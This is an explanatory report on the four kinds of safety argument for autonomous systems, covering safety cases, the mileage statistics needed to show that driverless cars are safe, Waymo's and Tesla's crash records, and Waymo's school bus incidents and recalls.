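# Four kinds of safety argument for autonomous systems: testing, formal proof, systematic decision-making and safety by design

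## What is a safety argument, and what are the four kinds?

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written such arguments for decades about nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and now write them about autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and robots that choose their own actions around people. Developers can support the claim in four main ways. They can point to test results and operating records, prove mathematically that the system obeys a safety rule, show that it chooses its actions by a sound procedure, or build it so that it can do little harm.

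A safety case is the full set of documented claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, date the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Before that, operators mostly claimed safety by meeting the regulator's detailed rules. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, notes that accidents like Piper Alpha happened even though safety standards existed and people knew of the dangers. The operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought the dangers through. A safety case requires them to do so, and some standards and laws now require the same of companies that make automated vehicles.

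### What the human driver used to cover

Much of the safety argument for an ordinary car relies on the driver. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazard by its severity, exposure and controllability, and the controllability rating assumes that a competent driver can react. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that credit for controllability generally lowers the integrity required of a component, so a part that was good enough with a driver may not be good enough without one. The paper's list of what drivers do, based partly on first-hand experience, includes pressing harder on the brake when power assistance fails, keeping control after a tyre blowout, and stopping the car by starlight when the headlights fail. In a driverless vehicle, the software must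 do all of this. A company that fits an autonomy kit to another maker's vehicle may have to guess at the assumptions about the driver because it never sees the analysis that contains them.

Drivers also hide a machine's weaknesses by avoiding the situations that expose them. Koopman, Kane and Black's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency brake that works poorly for obstacles in tight curves. If people habitually slow down for such curves, crash records won't show the defect, but it will appear when a driverless car takes the curves as fast as its tyres allow.

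The safety argument is quite different while a safety driver is still aboard. In *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) base the argument for public road tests on the human supervisor, who must be alert, respond to failures in time and manage them adequately. The failures must also be of a kind that a person can supervise. Hardly any of this argument applies to a vehicle without a safety driver.

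### Claims, arguments and evidence

Kelly says the purpose of a safety case is to communicate a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. He writes "acceptably" because absolute safety cannot be achieved. The context matters because almost anything, such as a house brick in his example, is dangerous if used in the wrong way.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. They define evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an argument, in the narrow sense, as the rule that connects the two. Engineers split the top claim into sub-claims until each one rests directly on evidence. For a driverless shuttle, one sub-claim might be that it brakes for pedestrians, and the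 evidence might be a set of trials on a closed track. The argument then has to explain why trials with dummies on a track are evidence of how the shuttle will behave around children on a street. Kelly found that people leave out this explanation. He had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost nothing on how that analysis related to the safety objectives.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that careful development can reduce the risk of automated vehicles but never eliminate it. Automotive standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. So the top claim of a safety argument is always about how much risk remains, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

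Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain that they improve safety than their wide use implies. Habli and colleagues favour them but concede that industries adopt them because they seem likely to work, and that critics find no robust evidence of their effect as a regulatory tool. An inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted how preparing a safety case can become mere paperwork.

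### Where the claim holds

The context of a road vehicle's safety case is mostly its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition in SAE J3016, the usual vocabulary for driving automation, and lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as typical contents. An ODD can be very narrow. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, contrasts low-speed shuttles that run on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that works only on dry, four-lane divided roads.

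Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, and that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. It can do so by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and usually a stop. If no driver is aboard, only the second option is available. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the ODD can narrow the ODD and try again.

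Shrinking the operational design domain (ODD) does not make the world inside it predictable. An open world is a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. Loba and colleagues use the nearly equivalent term "open context" for an environment that engineers cannot fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. An ODD of dry urban streets in daylight excludes snow and darkness, but it still includes Halloween, when costumes give pedestrians shapes that the training data may never have contained.

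### Deductive and inductive support

Evidence can support a claim deductively or inductively. In deductive support, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if a shuttle can never exceed 40 km/h, it will never be travelling at 50 km/h when it meets a pedestrian. Inductive support generalises from observations and makes the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. If the shuttle's speed limiter has worked on every journey so far, we have good reason to expect it to work tomorrow. Most real safety arguments combine the two. In this example, the deduction about the shuttle's speed depends on an induction about its limiter.

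Lee and colleagues describe traditional engineering as mainly deductive, with the drawback that deduction needs stable premises. Induction works better for systems whose behaviour engineers discover through trials, but it is only as good as the trials' coverage. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, consider safety-case arguments usually inductive. They call an argument valid when its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, a looser standard than in formal logic, and sound when the premises are also true. An argument can therefore become unsound when conditions on the street change, even if the document does not.

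Separating deductive from inductive steps in a written safety argument helps reviewers, who check a deductive step by looking for a false premise and an inductive step by looking for cases that the sample missed. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf et al., 2019) provides a set of standard argument fragments for separating them.

### One street and four arguments

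A driverless shuttle on its regular urban route approaches a van parked at the kerb at 40 km/h. A child may be standing behind the van, hidden from the shuttle's sensors, and may step into the road 16 m in front of the shuttle. Usually nobody is there, and the shuttle passes parked vans all day, so it would be useless if it stopped for each of them.

How could its developer argue that it is safe to let the shuttle drive past?

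| Argument | The system is safe because… | Main precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Test-and-evidence | it has performed safely in tests and in operation | Representative exposure: the tests and journeys resemble the conditions it will meet |
| Formal proof | a stated safety property follows mathematically from a model of the system and its surroundings | A true model and the right specification |
| Systematic decision-making | while running, it compares its options against the ways events could unfold and chooses by a stated rule | Adequate perception of the scene and prediction of the people in it |
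| Safety by design | its structure and limits remove hazards or contain failures | Known hazards and safeguards that fail independently of one another |

In a test-and-evidence argument, the developer would count the parked vehicles that the shuttle has passed without harm and add staged trials with a child-sized dummy. This evidence helps only to the extent that future streets, children and software resemble past ones. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a classic warning. Its designers reused a navigation system from Ariane 4 because of its record there, and flight 501 failed. A contributing factor was a software function that Ariane 4 had used but Ariane 5 did not need. The designers had left it in place to avoid requalifying the component.

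A formal proof would start from a property, for instance that the shuttle never strikes a pedestrian who moves no faster than a given speed. The engineer would derive this property from equations for the brakes and assumptions about the street. If a child then rides out on a scooter faster than that speed, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The property may also be the wrong one. If it covers only pedestrians ahead, it leaves out the cyclist whom the shuttle would hit by swerving hard. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* raises the general concern that the assumptions behind a proof may be vulnerable to edge cases, which are rare situations that need specific design attention.

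May Mobility, an American developer of driverless vehicles, makes the systematic decision-making argument for its own vehicles in its white paper *Autonomy at Scale* (2023). The software holds a set of policies, which are general behaviours such as following the car ahead or going a little slower. It simulates many plausible futures for each policy and rejects any policy that leads to a collision or close call in even one of them. From the rest it picks the one with the most comfortable progress. The company limits its claim to situations in which it can model human behaviour. The simulations also begin from whatever the perception system reports, so a child wholly hidden from the van would have to be added as an assumption. The white paper's example of an obstructed view is a person whom the sensors detect but cannot classify as a pedestrian or cyclist. The white paper is a good source for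 how the argument runs, but because it is promotional, it is poor evidence that the argument's preconditions hold.

Under safety by design, the developer might cap the shuttle's speed beside parked vehicles and add a separate emergency brake that overrides the main software. Neither measure depends on the main software judging the van correctly. But someone must have anticipated children behind vans, and the safeguards must not share a weakness. If the main software and the emergency brake rely on the same camera, mud on the lens disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

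### Other ways to divide the field

This working division into four kinds sorts arguments by where the confidence comes from, and other authors sort them differently. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) draw on safety cases they had encountered, mainly for ground vehicles, and discuss five common approaches: conformance to a standard written for non-autonomous systems, proven in use, field testing, simulation, and formal verification. Proven in use, field testing and simulation all count as test-and-evidence here, since each infers future safety from a sample of past behaviour. Formal verification matches formal proof. Systematic decision-making and safety by design are not among the five, though they present the five as examples, not a complete list. Conformance to a standard fits none of the four kinds, because it gives a reason to trust the engineers'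 methods and only indirectly the machine.

Kelly's older distinction explains that gap. He separates product arguments, which are based on the system itself, from process arguments, which are based on how people developed it, and reports that practitioners typically regard process arguments as weaker. The four kinds are all product arguments. A complete safety case needs more than these. Loba and colleagues, for example, want separate arguments for the development process, conformance to standards, legal compliance, the context and the soundness of the reasoning.

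The taxonomy of Lee and colleagues, built from a review of 112 studies, cuts across the fourfold division more sharply. They sort arguments into six types:

- demonstrative (layers of safeguards together meet the criteria)
- comparative (no worse than a baseline)
- risk-based
- causal or explanatory
- capability-oriented (the system cannot do the harmful thing)
- normative (it follows recognised standards)

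Lee and colleagues leave testing, field data and formal methods out of their types of argument because they class them as evidence. Strictly, they are right, since a proof or a test log doesn't support a claim until someone explains why it bears on that claim. "Formal proof argument" is shorthand for a proof plus that explanation. The fourfold division keeps the shorthand because the kind of evidence largely determines how the explanation tends to fail. Safety by design corresponds fairly well to their demonstrative and capability-oriented types. Systematic decision-making has no type of its own, perhaps because they are mainly concerned with generative AI rather than vehicles.

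The four kinds overlap, as Lee and colleagues expect their own categories to. The shuttle's simulation of futures is a feature of its design. The developer needs tests to show that the shuttle's perception is good enough for those simulations, and might use a proof to show that the emergency brake always overrides the main software. People also use the terms differently. Wagner and Carlan's framework has a "safe by design" pillar, which means that rigorous engineering and testing have dealt with the identified hazards. That covers much of what the table lists separately.

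### The system's decisions and the developer's decision

In this field, "decision" can mean a choice the shuttle makes while running, such as whether to slow down for the van. May Mobility's software makes that sort of choice five times a second. The word can also mean the developer's choice of whether to put the shuttle on the street at all, which a safety case exists to justify. *Building a credible case for safety*, a paper by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues about Waymo's driverless vehicles, describes the safety case as a formal way to explain how a company determines that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

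Developers usually have to decide on release before the evidence is complete. Wagner and Carlan consider it unrealistic to require conclusive proof at the outset. They want the developer to rely on validation, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and feedback after deployment, and to keep checking the safety claims once the fleet is running. If operating data contradict a claim, the developer's response may go as far as grounding the fleet.

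A systematic decision-making argument concerns how the shuttle chooses its actions, and it is one input to the developer's decision about whether to release the shuttle. Even if the shuttle chooses well in every future it simulates, releasing it may be a mistake if nobody knows how often its sensors miss a van.

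## How much safety can test results and road experience show?

The most direct way to learn how often a driverless vehicle fails is to drive it a long way and count the failures. A test-and-evidence argument uses that count to predict how often the vehicle will fail in future driving. The strength of the argument depends on how far the fleet has driven and how rare the event is. Deaths are so rare that the fleet must drive very large distances to support a claim about them.

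### The rule of three

A fleet that drives n miles without a death may still have a death rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. If every mile carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of the others, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or roughly 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate per mile is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

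Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did this calculation for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate on US roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

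A decade later the requirement has barely moved. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which works out at 272 million death-free miles. For the first half of 2026 the national rate was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), and that would raise the distance to 294 million. But the first half of the year tends to be safer. In 2014, for example, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* has the rate climbing from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, so the full-year figure is the fairer benchmark. (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator.)

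The 95% means that a fleet with a death rate above the bound would produce such a clean record at most one time in 20. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the fleet's death rate is within the bound. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the driving started.

### Why small improvements take so many miles

Most developers want to claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, not merely as safe. To show this, the gap between the deaths that human drivers would have caused and the deaths that the cars did cause must stand out from random variation. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, but the random variation grows only with their square root. Rearranged, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

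n = (1 − A)(z₁ + z₂)² / (H × A²)

Here H is the human death rate and A is the true improvement as a fraction. The two z values depend on the error rates we accept: 1.645 for a 5% chance of finding an improvement that doesn't exist, and 0.842 for a 20% chance of missing one that does. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 11 billion miles to show it at these error rates. A car that is only 5% safer needs 215 billion, because A is squared in the denominator, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

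The 275 million miles is lower than these figures only because the test allows no deaths. A car as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass the test one time in 20. A car 20% safer would pass about 9% of the time, and one ten times safer about 74% of the time. So only a car much safer than human drivers is likely to pass, even though the test is meant to show only that a car is at least as safe as they are.

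More common events require far fewer miles of driving. The table shows the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
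| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Within days of the report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested using the right-hand column. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He counted crashes instead of deaths and used RAND's graph to estimate a requirement of about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to kill than a human driver's. A car that almost never had minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at speed would pass his test but could still kill more people than human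 drivers do.

### The same limit in software, 1993

Two papers from 1993 had already described this limit for software in aircraft and other critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs. That helps only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish this independence at these failure rates either.

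In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which means updating an initial belief about the failure rate on the evidence. Someone who starts with no idea of the rate and watches a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running another t hours without failure. A failure-free record therefore supports a confident forecast only over a period much shorter than the record.

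Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the argument to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They expect developers to rely more on road evidence than the makers of older critical systems did, because machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a system before it operates.

The human rate of road deaths is easier to test against than a target of one failure in a billion hours. At 25 mph, the human rate is nearly three deaths in 10 million hours. A test fleet cannot check this in reasonable time, but a large commercial fleet can. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars would cover the required distance in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But that test would expose the public to the very risk it was meant to measure.

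### Counting engineering evidence as well as miles

Before road tests begin, developers have usually run simulations and verified components, and many have added a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian inference can take account of this work through a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. However, when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify.

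Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". The method then considers all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo and others developed it for conventional critical systems such as nuclear protection software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended it to vehicles, and to test records that include a few failures, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

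In their main example, the developer is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. When a test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the target rate, one hundredth of the human rate. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each death-free mile raises them slightly, because a bad car would have been more likely to kill someone. After n death-free miles, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε the target rate. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in RAND's calculation.

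If the developer's prior confidence is only 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles. The two approaches require about the same distance when prior confidence is near 50%. At 95%, conservative Bayesian inference requires no road miles, so the result depends heavily on who chose the prior confidence and why. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults. Such a record may exist for a simple emergency stop that relies on conventional software, but hardly any exists for a machine-learned driving system, so a figure of 90% there would be mostly opinion.

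The method also cannot justify a claim stricter than the target in the prior, no matter how many miles are driven. The model assumes a constant failure rate, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires the test miles to come from the same version of the software, which is hard to meet when updates are frequent.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the strongest record so far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences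 and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, at intersections between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
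| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The counts do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit it, which the car can do less to prevent.

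The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, and leave out motorways. They weight the human rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two drivers. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

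To account for chance, Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with an exact method for counts of rare events. Applying that method to the table, and treating the human benchmark as exact, gives a reduction of about 79% to 85% for injury crashes. For serious injuries the interval is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three events. Three may also be an undercount, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

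The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. For that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta figure is weak evidence by itself. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound there is about 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

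Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, first with data from 7.1 million miles and then, in 2025, from 56.7 million. Waymo's summary of the 2025 study reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections. The fleet has since driven almost five times as far, and these results have stayed the same or improved slightly, so they were probably not due to early luck.

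### Deaths

The road record cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would average three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if no crash involving a Waymo car had killed anyone, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. With one death, it would be about 1.75. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes the motorways and country roads that the comparison leaves out.

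Waymo therefore cites simulations as evidence of safety. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include deaths from mistakes that only software would make.

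The drop in serious injuries is better evidence. If Bishop's ratio between mild and severe crashes failed badly for driverless cars, we would expect a larger share of their injury crashes to be serious than among human drivers. The benchmark implies that about one in 18 injury crashes is serious for human drivers, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo, although the Waymo figure is again based on only three cases.

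### Why Tesla's figures answer a different question

Tesla's figures look just as impressive. In its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in use, and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas whose drivers were not using it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot makes driving more than five times safer.

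But a human driver supervises Autopilot and takes over when it makes a mistake, so the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. Software that needed a driver to intervene every thousand miles could still have an excellent crash record if the drivers were attentive, but it would be extremely dangerous without a driver. Waymo's miles are driven without a human supervisor in the car.

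Differences in road type also distort the comparison. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and that the software makes no difference. If people drive 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, they will have 1.3 crashes per million miles with it. If they drive only 30% of their other miles there, they will have 3.1 without it. The software would then seem to prevent more than half of all crashes. To remove this effect, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles by road type, as Waymo does in effect by restricting its comparison to surface streets.

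Comparisons with the national average also mix two definitions of a crash. Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, whereas police records include many milder ones.

Another popular statistic from supervised driving is miles between disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues consider it useful for planning tests but wrong, and potentially dangerous, as a measure of safety. It rewards companies for fewer takeovers, whether or not their cars are safer. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it too much and fail to step in when they should.

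### Disputes over the human benchmark

Average human drivers are a low standard for comparison, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the change from today's traffic, which is the usual way to evaluate a new safety technology, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain very little of the gap. It is still unknown how Waymo's cars compare on the road with a sober, attentive driver.

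The correction for unreported crashes is also open to question. Waymo has to report even slight contacts to the regulator, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but the national estimate may not fit its five cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The result doesn't depend on the correction, because the airbag and serious-injury comparisons show reductions at least as large without it.

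Waymo's count may be missing some injuries because its robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. Waymo points out that the count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as a collision between two other vehicles swerving around it. The police data for human drivers leave out such crashes too, but the omission would favour Waymo if its cars caused them more often than people do.

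Outside analysts object that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for differences between districts of a city but not for the time of day, and none of the five cities has much snow. The record is therefore strong evidence about the operational design domain in which Waymo collected it, but weak evidence about motorways or a northern winter.

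Waymo's figures also pool every software and hardware version since the driverless service began. The company says this is normal practice in vehicle safety research and that smaller groups would have too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect on road safety, but the pooled figures are weak evidence of how safe the newest software is. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether to release a new version.

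Almost all of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Outsiders can check much of it, since federal rules require the crash reports and Waymo offers its data for download, but Waymo counts the mileage itself.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an article in the American trucking magazine *Land Line*, summarises two federal investigations. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash. The school district had reported several such incidents with Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

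The other investigation concerns a student in Santa Monica who walked out quickly from between two queuing cars. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The count of injury crashes includes her case but not the school bus incidents, even though a car that repeatedly passes stopped school buses has a fault that could kill a child.

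## Why does testing alone not scale to an open world?

The mileage formulas assume that future driving will resemble past driving, that failures occur independently and at random, that the software stays the same, and that the count includes the events that matter. Each assumption can fail in an open world, and Waymo's trouble with school buses cast doubt on all four within a year.

### A repeated fault inside a good record

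On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to its report *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's software had by then driven over 100 million miles and was driving about two million more each week. Given that mileage, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

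Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes that autumn. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December.

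Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after it, a car passed a bus when a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had begun looking into the Austin cases, and its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), mentions another pass two days later on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the board then added a pass from 25 March.

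In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This shows that the problem survived the update, but it doesn't prove that the update achieved nothing, because the period after the fix was probably longer and more people were watching. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet ruled on the fix, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

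Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that none of the roughly two dozen Austin incidents up to January involved a collision. If one illegal pass in 1,000 struck a child, there would still be a 95% chance that 50 passes would cause no collision. The fleet could have this fault and still injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

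Human drivers break the same law. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by people. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but raw violation counts can't show whether it is, because people drive past far more buses than Waymo's cars do.

### Why miles are not independent trials

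Particular situations trigger software faults, whereas the rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, mile by mile. A car with a fault may fail nearly every time the triggering situation arises, and every other car with the same software has the same fault. Often the situations don't arise at random either. School buses, for example, run on weekday mornings and afternoons in term time. A fleet driving two million miles a week could cover 20 million miles in a ten-week summer holiday and provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

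Large fleets therefore produce less information than their mileage suggests. If 1,000 cars cross the same city on the same dry afternoon, they test its roads thoroughly but in only one kind of weather. A fault that appears only in freezing rain will go undetected, and may later affect all the cars on the same morning.

### New software and new cities

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo tied the school bus fault to software versions from its 20 August 2025 release until just before its 5 November release. These versions were on the road for 11 weeks, or about 22 million miles at the fleet's weekly rate. If Waymo's dates are right, the previous 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault, because a later update introduced it. The later incidents suggest that the date range was too narrow, that newer versions had a related fault, or that some passes had another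 cause, such as the remote assistant's mistake in January.

When software is updated, it is unclear how much of the old test record still applies. If assessors discard the record, they must start counting again at each release. At two million miles a week, the 275 million death-free miles of the RAND calculation would take more than two and a half years, far longer than most versions last. Keeping the whole record means assuming that the update changed nothing important. As a compromise, developers can use regression testing, which replays old situations on the new version to check that it still handles them, but this can miss faults that the update introduces elsewhere.

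A new city raises a similar problem. Suppose a company moves to a place where 5% of its miles are in snow, and its cars crash 20 times as often in snow as in the dry conditions it has recorded. Its overall crash rate is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the recorded one. The company could not have learned the factor of 20 from any number of dry miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo carried the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Waymo's published crash comparison covers five cities.

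That comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo later found a different fault. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the recall of up to 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo reported to the regulator in June 2026.

### The heavy tail

Road testing finds common problems quickly, but it may take a very long time to find the rest. A fleet might meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. If all the surprises come from ten kinds of situation, each occurring once per million miles, a ten-million-mile test will almost certainly meet every kind, and engineers can fix them all.

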